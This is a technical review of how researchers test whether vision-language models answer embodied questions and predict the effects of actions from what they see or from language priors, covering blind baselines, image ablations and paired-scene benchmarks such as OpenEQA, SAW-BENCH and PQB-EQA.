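# Do vision-language models predict the effects of actions from what they see, or guess from text? Evidence from embodied question answering

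## Embodied question answering, world models and language priors

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Most VLMs join a vision encoder, which turns an image into a list of numerical vectors, to a language model, which uses those vectors and the prompt to generate a reply. The language model has usually already learned from a very large body of text. A VLM can therefore answer a question about a picture using both the picture and what people tend to write about such pictures.

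Developers increasingly put VLMs into robots and wearable devices. Some also fine-tune a VLM on records of robot movement until it outputs actions. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that the resulting vision-language-action models (VLAs) inherit the VLM's semantic knowledge. They could also inherit any habit the VLM has of answering without regard to the scene.

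Embodied question answering (EQA) means answering questions about an environment from what an agent perceives there, often after moving or acting in it. *Embodied Question Answering* (Das, Datta and colleagues, 2017) gave the task its name. In that paper, an agent starts at a random spot in a simulated house, with one forward-facing camera and no floor plan, and receives a question such as "What color is the car?" It has to work out that cars are usually kept in garages, find the garage, and report the colour of that particular car.

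*OpenEQA* (Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues, 2024) describes the two forms of embodied question answering (EQA) now in common use. In episodic-memory EQA, the agent gets a question and a recorded walk through a building, and answers from the recording. This suits smart glasses, whose wearer might ask where the keys are. In active EQA, the agent gets a question and a starting position, and must explore before it answers, like a home robot that checks the pantry for canned tomatoes. The *OpenEQA* benchmark has 1,636 questions with known answers about more than 180 real places, and 557 of the questions can also be used in the active form. *ObsGraph* (2026) reports results on both forms, and *Enter the Mind Palace* (2025) combines them by requiring a robot to recall earlier visits and also explore.

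The difference matters when an answer is wrong. A model given a recording had the evidence in its input and failed to use it, but an exploring agent may never have come across the evidence.

Most EQA questions are about what is in a building and where, and few are about what would happen if the agent did something. A model could correctly answer every question about where a mug is and still fail to predict what would happen if the agent pushed it.

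### World models

A world model is an internal representation of the state of an environment, with a way to predict how actions change that state. Write s for the state (where everything is and what condition it is in), o for an observation such as a camera image, and a for an action. With t counting the steps, and ŝ for the model's estimate of the state, a world model needs two functions:

ŝₜ = g(ŝₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

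ŝₜ₊₁ = f(ŝₜ, aₜ)

The function g computes the state estimate from the previous estimate, the last action and the new observation. The transition function f gives the next state for any action the agent might take. *A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two parts, with probability distributions in place of single values. *WoW* (2025) adds the agent's current plan as an input to f.

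The estimate is necessary because an agent never receives s itself, a condition engineers call partial observability. A camera doesn't show the inside of the cupboard or the room next door, and things that were visible a moment ago leave the frame. First-person video makes this worse because hands and held objects tend to cover the most informative part of the frame (Zamani and Ziaeetabar, 2026, *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video*). To estimate the state well, an agent has to keep track of things it can no longer see.

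Suppose a robot arm faces a table where a mug stands 10 centimetres from the right-hand edge. If a cereal box now hides the edge but an earlier image showed it, a good state estimate keeps the edge where it was. Forward world modelling means predicting the state that results from taking an action in the current state. For example, pushing the mug 5 centimetres to the right leaves it on the table, but pushing it 20 centimetres makes it fall. Inverse world modelling means working out which action led from one observed state to the next. If the mug is now 5 centimetres from the edge, something moved it 5 centimetres to the right. The inverse problem supplies both states, so the model doesn't have to predict an unseen outcome, though several actions may fit (a push from the left, a pull from the right). *ENACT* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned both problems into ordering puzzles for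 VLMs.

Perception and prediction can fail separately, so *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (Gao, Pi and colleagues, 2025) tests them separately. VLMs mispredicted simple physical events even in cases where they had answered the perception questions correctly.

Hou and colleagues note that authors also use "world model" more loosely, for video generators and for whatever predictive structure may exist inside a large robot policy. Hou and colleagues themselves require the predicted future to change with the action as well as be plausible. A system that always generates a convincing video of a mug falling cannot help a robot choose between a short push and a long one. A VLM has no component labelled f or g, and whether anything inside it performs their functions is an empirical question.

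### Three ways to reach a right answer

Suppose a VLM receives an image of the table and the question "The robot pushes the mug 20 centimetres to the right. What happens?" Its answer, that the mug falls, is correct. At least three processes could have produced it.

The model may have used the observed state to predict that the mug would go over the edge, by locating the mug and the edge and comparing the distance between them with the length of the push.

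A model that predicts a pushed mug will fall may have relied on a language prior, an expectation about the answer that comes from regularities in text and does not depend on the scene shown. People seldom write about pushing a mug unless it falls. A grounded answer depends on the particular scene and would change if the relevant part of the scene changed.

The model may instead have matched a visual cue without predicting anything. For example, its training data may have paired images of mugs near edges with the word "falls". Its answer would then depend on the image but not on the action. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, notes that many video questions can be answered from the text alone, a single frame or static appearance. *Diagnosing and Correcting Bias in MLLM for Long Video Understanding* (2026) separates wrong answers that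 the wording makes plausible from those that a conspicuous but misleading stretch of video makes plausible.

The three processes give the same reply here and come apart when something changes.

| Source of the answer | The table edge is much farther away | The question has new wording but the same meaning | The robot pushes left, away from the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the observed state | Changes to "stays on the table" | Stays the same | Changes to "stays on the table" |
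| Language prior | Stays the same | May change | Changes only if text suggests a different outcome for the new words |
| Visual cue matching | Changes if the cue was nearness to the edge | Usually stays the same | Stays the same, and is now wrong |

The last column needs care, because the question normally gives the action in words. Even without an image, a language model will give different answers for "nudge" and "shove", so an answer that varies with the action is weak evidence of prediction. Varying both the scene and the action is a better test. For example, the mug could start 10 or 60 centimetres from the edge and be pushed 5 or 20 centimetres towards it. It falls only when it starts 10 centimetres away and is pushed 20. A model that ignores the scene must give the same answer to the 20-centimetre push at both distances, so one of those answers is wrong. A model that ignores the action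 will likewise be wrong about one of the two pushes from 10 centimetres.

Even so, a crude rule such as "near the edge plus a long push means it falls" passes all four cases. Rules like this, which combine what the image shows with how the question is worded, are common. Dancette, Cadene and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched a standard set of questions about photographs for simple rules that predict the answer. They found about 50,000 rules based on question words alone, 77,000 based on the objects in the image alone, and roughly a million that combined the two. A fine enough set of such rules begins to resemble a transition function, so the difference between matching and predicting is a matter of degree. In practice, the two can be distinguished by how well the answers hold up on distances, objects and actions that the rules did not cover.

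Models can also get cues from the number of images rather than their content. In *Answering Without Arriving*, Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) built an EQA benchmark in simulated houses and then audited it. One set of questions was about how many rooms the robot had entered. When the test supplied selected frames from the route, the number of frames equalled the right answer in 69 of 116 questions, so counting the images would score 59.5%. Models given those frames scored 67 to 68%. This does not show that the models counted frames, but it makes their score poor evidence that they followed the route.

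### When a prior helps and when it is a fault

There is nothing wrong with a prior as such. Das and colleagues wanted their agent to have common sense about where people keep cars, because a robot that searched every bedroom first would be useless. Probability theory gives the prior a definite place. For two candidate answers A and B, a question q and an observation o, Bayes's rule says:

log [P(A | o, q) / P(B | o, q)] = log [P(A | q) / P(B | q)] + log [P(o | A, q) / P(o | B, q)]

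The first term on the right is the prior, and the second is the evidence from the image. The second term is zero when the image is uninformative, which leaves the prior as the best available guide, and it should dominate when the image is clear.

Models can also answer many questions correctly from priors alone. Researchers have run EQA baselines without images since 2018. In the baseline that Majumdar and colleagues included, GPT-4 scored 33.5% from the questions alone, compared with 49.6% for GPT-4V with images and 86.8% for people. They attribute GPT-4's score to regularity in the world, which lets a model guess many answers. Such guesses are much less useful than the score suggests to a user who wants to know about her own kitchen.

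Priors become a problem when they replace or override evidence. They replace it when the agent never gathers it. Garg and colleagues had a small VLM navigate their simulated houses towards a target and then answer questions about the reference route to it. The model reached the target in none of 200 episodes but answered 45.5% of the questions correctly. It scored 45.4% when given the name of the target room but no images. Random guessing would score 33.0%, and images from the correct route raised the model's score to 57.4%.

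The agent's own images changed its answers, despite the near-tie with the blind version. The agent did far better than the blind version on whether an object had gone out of view (61.8% against 36.3%) and far worse on whether an object existed (40.7% against 57.5%). Gains and losses across question types largely cancelled out, which left the overall scores close.

In an override, the model answers from expectation even though the evidence is in the image. For example, a model shown a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder may call the bird a parrot (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026, *Believing Is Seeing*). Vankadaru and DuTell tested eleven open models on pictures that contradict expectation, and the models gave the answer that the image supported in 64 to 82% of cases. Blurring the image and strengthening the prior each lowered that share, and the two effects were additive in log-odds, as Bayes's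 rule would predict. Together, they explained only 3 to 10% of the variation on held-out cases. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) found lower final accuracy under very strong priors even where the models had already answered every question about the visual evidence correctly, so poor perception does not fully explain the errors.

VLMs can also rely too much on the image. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports on five models that had to say what is normally true while the image showed something else. Their accuracy fell from 86–96% without a conflict to 17.7–55.7% with one, because they described the image instead. The general claim that VLMs ignore images is therefore too strong.

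### Datasets that need vision and models that use it

A single accuracy figure shows neither whether someone could solve a dataset without vision nor whether a given model uses vision, which is a separate question.

Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026), in *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, offer two simple measures. The Blind Gap is accuracy without video minus chance level, the score expected from random answers. The Visual Gain is accuracy with video minus accuracy without it. They ran the same four VLMs on several sets of questions about traffic accidents. On one set, MM-AU, the models averaged 53.3% without video and 48.6% with it, where chance was 20%. On another, SUTD-TrafficQA, they averaged 30.9% without video and 42.7% with it, where chance was 25%. The gain on SUTD-TrafficQA suggests that these models can use video. Much of the problem with MM-AU lay in its questions,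 where one stock answer was correct 234 times.

Models also differ on the same material. *To See or To Please* (2026) compared VLMs of similar accuracy by replacing their images with blank ones. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL declined to answer in 98% of cases, while Pixtral acknowledged the blank image in 2 of 1,000 responses, a difference that cannot come from the dataset.

Whether a dataset can be solved from text doesn't settle how a model solves it. A model with access to the images may still have used them, even if the text was enough. If the text isn't enough, a model that does well must be using the images, but it could be matching visual cues rather than predicting what will happen. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, wrote new questions for 540 images and found that six open-weight models scored only about 1 to 9% with the images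 withheld. Those questions need the image, but answering them correctly doesn't show that a model predicted anything. Questions within a dataset also usually differ in what they require. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) recommends sorting them by whether they need only the text, one frame, a short clip or the whole video.

### What "genuine" prediction could mean

Saying that a VLM "genuinely" predicts the effects of actions can mean two things. In the behavioural sense, prediction is genuine if the model's answer changes when moving the edge or changing the push would change the outcome, and stays the same otherwise. In the internal sense, it is genuine if the model internally represents the state, such as the distance from the mug to the edge, and uses that representation to reach its answer.

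A model can represent a scene internally and still fail a behavioural test. Vankadaru and DuTell cite work in which researchers could still read the visual evidence from a model's internal activity when the model had answered from its prior. Such a model carries information about the eagle but outputs "parrot". A patchwork of narrow rules might also pass a behavioural test without any single representation of the state. Removing or altering images and watching an agent act both test behaviour. Evidence of an internal representation has to come from measuring the model's activations and then changing them, since information inside a model may have no effect on its output.

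## Tests that remove the images

The simplest way to find out whether a model needed the images is to ask it the same questions without them. Its score without images is called its blind baseline. When the blind baseline is almost as high as the score with images, the score with images is weak evidence that the model used them.

### Three ways to get a blind score

A hypothetical test has 100 questions about pushed mugs, each with the options "falls" and "stays on the table", and "falls" is correct for 70 of them. The tester removes the images but keeps the questions, options and scoring the same. Random guessing would score about 50, and always answering "falls" would score 70. A VLM that scores 75 with images is therefore 25 points above chance but only 5 points above always answering "falls".

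Researchers get blind answers, meaning answers given without the images, in three ways, which can produce very different scores on the same test. The oldest is to train a small model on only the questions and answers in the dataset's training split, then run it on the test. The model learns which answers go with which words, so if "falls" is the usual answer to a certain kind of question, it soon learns to answer "falls". The score measures how predictable the dataset's answers are from its questions, not how any particular VLM behaves.

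Researchers can also test a VLM without giving it the images or training it on the dataset. The model then has to rely on what it already knows, such as how people write about mugs. Some models refuse to answer, and testers often mark a refusal as wrong, so the score without images understates how well the model could have guessed.

In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) recommend a harsher check, in which designers fit a text model to the test questions themselves before releasing the test. The designers split the test into five parts, train the model on the text and answers of four, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this until every question has been scored by a model that was not trained on its answer. The method can expose patterns that exist only in the released test. For example, "falls" might happen to be the correct answer to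 every mug question with a wooden table in the designers' final selection.

### Question-only models on the first EQA dataset

Das and colleagues generated the questions for their 2017 dataset from templates such as "What color is the …?" and "What room is the … located in?" They discarded questions whose answers varied too little from house to house, because those answers would be too easy to guess. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (Anand and colleagues, 2018) showed that many guessable questions remained.

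One text-only baseline found the same question in the training data, or the one that shared the most words with it, and gave that question's most common answer. It scored 48.5% on the test, compared with 17.2% for always giving the most common answer in the dataset. The best published agent, which had to move through the house, scored 53.6% when it started 10 steps from the object and 44.3% when it started 50 steps away. A second baseline averaged the vectors for the words in the question and passed the result to a linear classifier. It scored higher than every published agent at every distance, except the best agent at 10 steps.

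The lookup table worked because all but 6 of the 933 test questions also appeared in the training data, and because some answers were much more common than others. Text models did poorly when these conditions didn't hold. The word-averaging baseline scored 53% on questions about colours and 52% on questions about rooms, but 9% on questions about what was on or next to an object, which were rare in training and had more varied answers.

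These results left open whether the agents had failed to reach the evidence or failed to use it. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, separated the two by giving the question-answering part of Das and colleagues' system the last five frames of the correct route. They then ran the same network with either the images or the question replaced by zeros. On houses the models had not seen before, the full model scored 64.0%, the question-only version 48.8% and the image-only version 44.2%. Always giving the most common answer scored 19.8%.

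Having the right images raised a model's score by about 15 points. Anand and colleagues ran a similar test on an earlier version of the data and got 56%, also above their text-only models. Much of the agents' difficulty was therefore in reaching the object. An agent that ends up in the wrong room sees frames irrelevant to the question, which can lead it to a worse answer than the lookup table would have given.

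Thomason and colleagues also tested IQUAD V1, another set of questions about simulated rooms, in which the designers had randomised the arrangement of objects. The question-only model scored 41.7%, the same as a stock answer, while a model with a map of every object scored 88.3%. High blind scores can thus be avoided in embodied question answering, but much more easily in simulation, because rearranging thousands of real kitchens at random is impractical.

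### Blind GPT-4 on OpenEQA

OpenEQA has questions that people wrote freely about real buildings, and it has no training questions to memorise. The 33.5% that GPT-4 scored without images therefore came from general knowledge and lucky guesses. GPT-4V scored 49.6% with images, and LLaMA-2, an open model, scored 28.3% without them.

The 16-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4V is only a rough measure of what the images contributed. GPT-4 answered all 1,636 questions, but GPT-4V answered only 500 because access to the model was limited. Also, when a sighted agent said it lacked the information to answer, Majumdar and colleagues used the blind model's answer instead, although in principle they counted such replies as wrong. This made little difference to GPT-4V's score, since it declined to answer at most 12% of the time. It mattered more for agents in which GPT-4 read written descriptions of the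 frames or lists of detected objects. Those agents declined up to 55% of the time, so a good part of their score may have come from the blind model.

Images helped less in the active form of the test, where the agent had to explore. GPT-4V scored 41.8% and blind GPT-4 scored 35.5%, a difference of less than two standard errors. Two agents in which GPT-4 received lists of objects did slightly worse than blind GPT-4. The agents had explored without regard to the question and collected long, mostly irrelevant records. This resembles the 2018 result, though the language models here were far more capable.

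### Patterns hidden in the test questions

Brown and colleagues found that a test can be open to guessing even when a pretrained model scores near chance on it without images. They compared the score of Qwen2-7B, a language model with no vision, on part of each test before and after training it on the other parts.

On VSI-Bench, which has questions about counts, sizes and directions in videos of real rooms, the text model's score rose from 24.7 to 42.7. On CV-Bench, which uses single images, it rose from 47.3 to 60.3. The patterns behind these gains were often simple. The answer to over half of the VSI-Bench counting questions was "2". In CV-Bench questions about which of two objects was closer, books were the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that included them, and a bookcase was the right answer in none of the 42 that included one.

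Fitting did not raise the score on MMMU, a set of exam-style questions from many disciplines, which went from 34.2 to 33.6. Yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image. Large models can guess answers on MMMU from prior knowledge, whereas on VSI-Bench they can guess from regularities learned from the benchmark itself. Simply withholding the images will mostly detect guessing from prior knowledge.

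The second problem is that a higher score after training may not reflect better spatial understanding. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 questions about other rooms, which they generated with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with video, and almost as much without video, from 25.9 to 44.7. The fine-tuned model may still have used the video, but most of its improvement did not depend on it.

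Brown and colleagues propose repairing a test by removing questions in batches. The designer removes the questions that the text model answers best, refits the model to those that remain, and repeats until the number removed reaches a limit or no question scores above a threshold. Refitting is necessary because each removal changes how common each answer is among the remaining questions. If a designer removes many questions with the answer "2", "3" may become a good guess.

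The released version of the repaired benchmark, VSI-Bench-Debiased, was made by removing 2,768 of the 5,130 questions with hand-written filters based on answer statistics. The fine-tuned video model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with video, so the difference grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Deleting the same number of questions at random left the difference at 12.4. The automated procedure, run separately within each question type, raised it to between 14.1 and 14.7.

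The filters also changed what the test covers, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore treat the filtered version as a separate test, not a replacement. They did not refit the text model to the remaining questions.

### How much of the score text recovers

A blind score of 31% means one thing if the sighted model scores 35% and another if it scores 90%. A useful summary is the share of the sighted model's above-chance accuracy that text alone recovers:

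R = (B − c) / (S − c)

Here B is the blind score, S is the score with images and c is chance level. In Korkut and colleagues' terms, R is the Blind Gap divided by the sum of the Blind Gap and the Visual Gain. R is 0 when the blind model does no better than chance and 1 when images add nothing to the score.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SAW-BENCH*, report all three numbers. People wearing smart glasses recorded 786 videos as they walked around, and the 2,071 multiple-choice questions mostly concern the wearer's own position and movement. For example, a question might ask what shape the route had, or how to get back to the start. GPT-5.2 scored 41.04% with the video and 31.34% without it, and chance was 27.49%. This gives

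R = (31.34 − 27.49) / (41.04 − 27.49) = 3.85 / 13.55 ≈ 0.28

Text alone therefore recovers about 28% of GPT-5.2's score above chance. With this many questions, the blind score has a sampling error of about 2 points either way, which alone could move R between roughly 14% and 43%. R also depends on the baseline, and falls to 16% if c is set to 29.55%, the score from always giving the most frequent answer.

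The overall figure also hides large differences between tasks:

| SAW-BENCH task | Chance | GPT-5.2 without video | GPT-5.2 with video | Share recovered from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-localisation | 34.00 | 38.00 | 45.50 | 35% |
| Relative direction | 25.90 | 23.02 | 25.78 | Undefined in practice |
| Route shape | 21.43 | 36.63 | 50.55 | 52% |
| Reverse route plan | 27.51 | 24.02 | 44.98 | None |
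| Spatial memory | 28.00 | 38.00 | 63.00 | 29% |
| Spatial affordance | 56.17 | 54.32 | 62.96 | None |

Text recovers about half of the performance on route shape and none of it on planning the way back. On relative direction, which makes up 40% of the benchmark, GPT-5.2 does no better than chance even with the video, so the formula divides by almost zero and its result is meaningless. R can also exceed 1, as it does on MM-AU, the set of accident questions that Korkut and colleagues' models answered better without the video.

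Blind performance (B) and sighted performance (S) should come from the same model. Gemini 3 Flash had the best SAW-BENCH score of any model tested, 53.89%, but dividing GPT-5.2's blind performance by Gemini's sighted performance would give a ratio that also reflects differences in what the two models know. A small R doesn't mean that a model has extracted most of the useful information in the video, since people scored 91.55%.

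Li and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 a written description of each video instead of the video itself. It scored 31.34%, the same as with no description. The general descriptions evidently left out how the wearer had moved and turned.

### Causal Plan

SAW-BENCH is mostly about where the observer went. Causal-Plan-Bench, introduced in *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing the effects of actions. Its 1,200 questions about first-person and robot videos are divided evenly among 12 tasks. Six tasks are multiple choice with four options and cover the conditions an action needs and the changes it causes. The other six require written answers about how steps depend on each other, what happens if a condition fails, or how to repair a bad plan. GPT-5.6-sol marks the written answers against a rubric.

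Without visual input, GPT-5.6-sol's overall score fell from 36.99 to 20.07, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 38.18 to 19.42. On the multiple-choice tasks, these two models and a third that Lu and colleagues trained averaged between 22% and 26% without images, as did two text-only language models. Guessing would score 25%. GPT-5.6-sol's accuracy on those tasks fell from 37.8% to 23.7%, which eliminated its entire advantage over guessing.

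Lu and colleagues' control removed the images and also metadata derived from the videos, so the 17-point drop is the combined effect of losing both. They caution that the comparison doesn't isolate the images. The results still show that the questions and options alone are not enough, but they don't show how much of the difference comes from a model's own vision.

The written tasks were easier to answer without the images. GPT-5.6-sol scored 14.1 without them and 33.7 with them on how steps fit together, and 18.9 and 38.6 on failures and repairs. These tasks have no natural chance level. If a random answer would score zero, the model recovered 42% and 49% of its scores from text alone. These shares are upper limits, because a higher chance level would reduce both. Partial recovery is unsurprising, since a written answer can earn partial credit and some questions state the goal or the hypothetical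 condition. For example, someone told that a container has to be opened and then washed can explain, without seeing it, that opening it lets the sponge in.

Lu and colleagues also trained their own model, Causal Planner. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on a million questions with written reasoning, beginning with single steps and moving on to longer sequences, and then used reinforcement learning on tasks about failure and recovery. The overall score rose from 33.23 to 45.28, above GPT-6-astra's 43.04. Domain experts scored 86.97, though they came from the team that had helped develop the tasks.

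Causal Planner's multiple-choice results suggest that it did not just learn patterns in the questions. Training raised its accuracy on those tasks from 35.8% to 46.7%, but it scored 26.0% without visual input. On VSI-Bench, LLaVA-Video's score without visual input rose by 19 points after training on similar questions. The comparison is good evidence that Causal Plan's multiple-choice questions contain few patterns that a model can learn from the text.

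The results on the written tasks are harder to interpret. Causal Planner averaged 19.8 on them without visual input, compared with 10.9 for Qwen3-8B, a language model with no vision. The difference is weak evidence that some of the improvement comes from knowing how to phrase an answer, because Lu and colleagues did not start from Qwen3-8B. GPT-5.6-sol annotated the videos, wrote the training questions and reasoning, supplied the reward and marked the test, so its marks could favour a model trained to answer in its style. However, two other models also ranked Causal Planner first among the five models they marked.

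Causal Planner improved by 3.5 to 4.9 points on three outside benchmarks without further training. Lu and colleagues did not test it on a robot.

### Newer models, static images and filtered questions

The most recent blind results come from *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of single images. It reduced each of 960 questions from ten benchmarks to a choice between the right answer and one wrong answer, and tested 20 models, including GPT-6-Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with and without the images. Without the images, all 20 scored between 49% and 60%, where chance was 50%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 93.5% with the images, so at most 23% of its above-chance accuracy remained without them.

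More capable language models did not guess well on these questions without the images, although guessing might have been expected to improve with capability. The best of them answered nearly every question correctly with the images. Several of the ten benchmarks were designed to test visual detail or word order, which probably made guessing harder. The results make it unlikely that the newest models' high scores on picture questions come mainly from text. Each question comes with one still picture, so the tests don't measure how models handle motion or action.

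Kang and colleagues also showed that the human scores usually reported alongside these results depend on how people are tested. People scored 67% when they saw each image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81% when they read the question first and could take their time. Of the 20 models, 13 scored above 67% and six scored above 81%.

Some designers try to avoid creating guessable questions. In *ERQA-Plus*, Yang and Fernando (2026) used GPT-4o to write questions about images from robots, Gemini 3 Pro to judge them, and GPT-4o again to revise those judged weak. They told GPT-4o to leave visual clues out of the wording and to make the wrong options plausible. Gemini scored each question from 0 to 10 on criteria that included whether it was grounded in the image and had exactly one correct answer. The process produced 1,766 questions about 711 images.

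This sort of filter can catch ambiguous questions and wrong labels, but the judge sees the image and the correct answer while it scores. A blind run would test its judgment that a question needs the image. That test matters most for the category Yang and Fernando call plausible event prediction, where Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking scored 86.8%, because a language prior provides knowledge of what usually happens next. Without a blind score for comparison, the 86.8% isn't evidence that the model predicted anything from the scene.

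MMStar, another image benchmark, excludes questions that language models had answered correctly without the image. Brown and colleagues found that their text model scored 24.2 on the remaining questions, about the same as guessing, and gained only 5.4 points when they fitted it to the test. On the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, the model scored 25.5 before fitting and gained 13.6 points.

### What a high or low blind score leaves open

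A high blind score doesn't prove that the sighted model ignores the image. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without images and 65 with them. It may have kept all 60 correct answers and added 5, or it may have lost 35 and gained 40, in which case the images changed most of its answers. To a lesser degree, Garg and colleagues' navigating agent also gained on some types of question and lost on others. Even when an answer stays the same, the sighted model may have got it from the image, and the tester would have to change the image to find out.

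A low blind score shows that the questions need visual input, but a model can use the video and still lose track of the scene. On SAW-BENCH, when the person wearing the camera walked in a straight line while turning their head from side to side, Gemini 3 Flash called the route a zigzag in 60% of cases and Qwen3-VL 235B in 53%. A blind model could not have mistaken the swinging view for a change of course, so both models were using the video.

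Qwen3-VL 235B also scored 90% on relative direction when the wearer had walked straight, 9% after one turn and 28% after two. A model that tracked the wearer's position would get worse gradually. Because the score fell far below chance after a single turn, the model seems instead to overuse an answer that suits straight walks, though the scores alone aren't enough to establish this. On spatial memory questions, models often treated an object that was out of view as if it had never been there, relying on the current frames rather than an estimate of the room's state.

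Causal Plan also includes tasks that may require vision but not prediction. Two of its three tasks on effects provide a clip of the action and require the model to identify the resulting change in position or function. Lu and colleagues ended their clips at visible transitions, such as the release of an object or the completion of a placement, so a clip may show the result and the model may only have to recognise it. The questions about what would happen if a condition failed are closer to prediction, because the video can't show an outcome that never occurred. GPT-5.6-sol scored 37.9 out of 100 on these questions with full input. However, the questions state the hypothetical condition in words, and they belong to the group of written tasks on which the model recovered up to half of its score from text alone.

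Blind tests also cannot detect shortcuts that use the image. Dancette, Cadene and colleagues found simple rules for answering questions about photographs, and most of these rules combined a word in the question with an object in the picture. A model that relies on such a rule will do well with the image and fail without it, and so will a model that predicts the effects of actions.

Thomason and colleagues recommended removing each input in turn. Their image-only model, which never received the question, answered 44.2% of questions correctly by naming a prominent colour or the type of room. The equivalent test for questions about the effects of actions is to show the scene and leave out the action. If a model still answers correctly that the mug falls, without being given the direction or distance of the robot's push, the correct answer didn't depend on predicting the effect of that push.

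## Tests that change the images or pair each question with two scenes

A model may have used the image even when it could have guessed the answer from the text. Testers can check by changing the image instead of removing it. If they move the table edge far away and the model still predicts that the mug will fall, its answer did not depend on the edge.

### Wrong scenes, black frames and noise

Ilinykh, Emampoor and Dobnik (2022), in *Look and Answer the Question*, removed the images from an EQA system in one experiment and changed them in another, and the results seem at first to conflict. They used the question-answering part of Das and colleagues' system, which takes the last five frames of a route and chooses among 35 answers. About 85% of the questions were about the colour of an object, and the rest were about which room an object was in.

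In the first experiment, a version of the network trained with images answered 38.0% of the questions correctly. A separate version trained on the questions alone answered 36.2% correctly, 1.8 points lower.

In the second experiment, they kept the version trained with images and changed the images only at test time:

| Images at test time | All questions | Colour, room named | Colour, no room named | Which room |
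|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scene | 38.0% | 37.4% | 52.8% | 22.2% |
| Wrong scene | 26.6% | 26.4% | 30.7% | 22.2% |
| Black | 24.6% | 25.8% | 21.7% | 22.2% |
| Random noise | 21.1% | 25.8% | 19.4% | 0% |

Both results can hold because they concern different networks. The network without vision learned which answers usually go with which questions, so its score measures how predictable the dataset is. The network with vision learned to compute its answers from both the question and the image, so changing the image changes its answers, even if the correct image had added little accuracy.

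Ilinykh and colleagues trained a third network on black frames. It scored 32.3% when tested on black frames, while the sighted network scored 24.6% on the same input. Neither had any evidence about the scene, so the gap reflects how they were trained. A drop in score after an ablation therefore shows that a model depends on its images, but not that the images were helping much.

Ilinykh and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for matches that would happen by chance:

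κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of correct answers, and pₑ is the share expected if the model gave the same mix of answers but assigned them to questions at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for answers no better than random assignment. The sighted network had a kappa of −0.005 with the correct images, and no network exceeded 0.024 in any condition. At face value, this means the sighted network got 38% of answers right by giving common answers often. By the formula, pₑ is then about 38% with the correct images and 26% with the wrong ones, so the wrong images seem mainly to have made the network give common answers less often.

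The kappa values are surprisingly low, though. A model with similar accuracy that gave the same colour for every colour question and the same room for every room question would have a kappa of about 0.1, just from telling the two kinds of question apart. The values support the view that the network had learned little about particular scenes, but they shouldn't be taken as a precise measure.

Flaws in the data caused some of the errors. Some scenes rendered so badly that a person would struggle to interpret them, and the colour labels came from a palette designed for maximum contrast, not for describing furniture. In one example, the network called a sofa tan, which was arguably correct but did not match the answer key.

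Black and noisy frames also have a weakness as a test. The sighted network was not trained on anything like them, so its output might go wrong because the input is unfamiliar rather than because evidence is missing. Pictures of another house avoid this problem, since they have the same sort of furniture, textures and lighting as the training images but almost never show the object in question. Ilinykh and colleagues shuffled the questions between routes, and put the chance of a question being paired with suitable frames below 1%. The network's score still fell by 11.4 points with wrong scenes, compared with 13.4 for black frames, so unfamiliar input cannot explain most of the drop.

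It may explain some of the further drop with noise. Ilinykh and colleagues suggest instead that the network could still use general visual patterns in the wrong houses. Their results fit either explanation. Unlike a black frame, a wrong scene can also mislead the network. If the question is about the colour of a stove, a picture of a red stove in another kitchen is evidence for the wrong answer.

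Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, replaced pictures with noise for eight VLMs, the strongest of which was GPT-4.1. The models still averaged more than 95% on commonsense questions written for ordinary pictures, but did much worse on questions about the odd feature of a counterintuitive picture. They evidently didn't need the pictures to answer the commonsense questions, though they may still use them when they're available.

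### One question, two scenes

A benchmark designer can also make guessing from the question useless by pairing each question with two environments that give different answers. Shelton, Wingerd and colleagues (2025) call this per-question balancing in *Grounded, or a Good Guesser?* and use it in PQB-EQA, a set of 424 examples in the video game Minecraft. One question is whether the houses to the southwest have cobwebs, and the answer is "yes" in one environment and "no" in the other.

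A blind model receives the same question and options both times, so it has the same probability of choosing each answer. Let p be its probability of giving the answer that is correct in the first environment, and q its probability of giving the one that is correct in the second. Its expected accuracy over the pair is:

(p + q) / 2 ≤ 1/2

The limit holds because p and q cannot add up to more than 1. Knowing more about Minecraft does not help, and neither does training on the questions, as in Brown and colleagues' check, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two environments as long as the options appear in the same order.

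Balancing answers over a whole dataset does not give that guarantee. Shelton and colleagues imagine environments that always contain dogs and never cats. A designer could ask about dogs in 50 of them and about cats in another 50, and the answers would be half "yes" and half "no". A blind model could still answer every question correctly by saying "yes" to dogs and "no" to cats.

Looser balancing can still work. *Multi-Target Embodied Question Answering* (2019) introduced 19,287 yes/no questions, such as comparisons between objects, after filtering out those whose answers were heavily skewed toward yes or no. Question-only models scored close to chance. But the designers had to run these models to learn that the filtering had worked, whereas complete pairing rules out guessing in advance.

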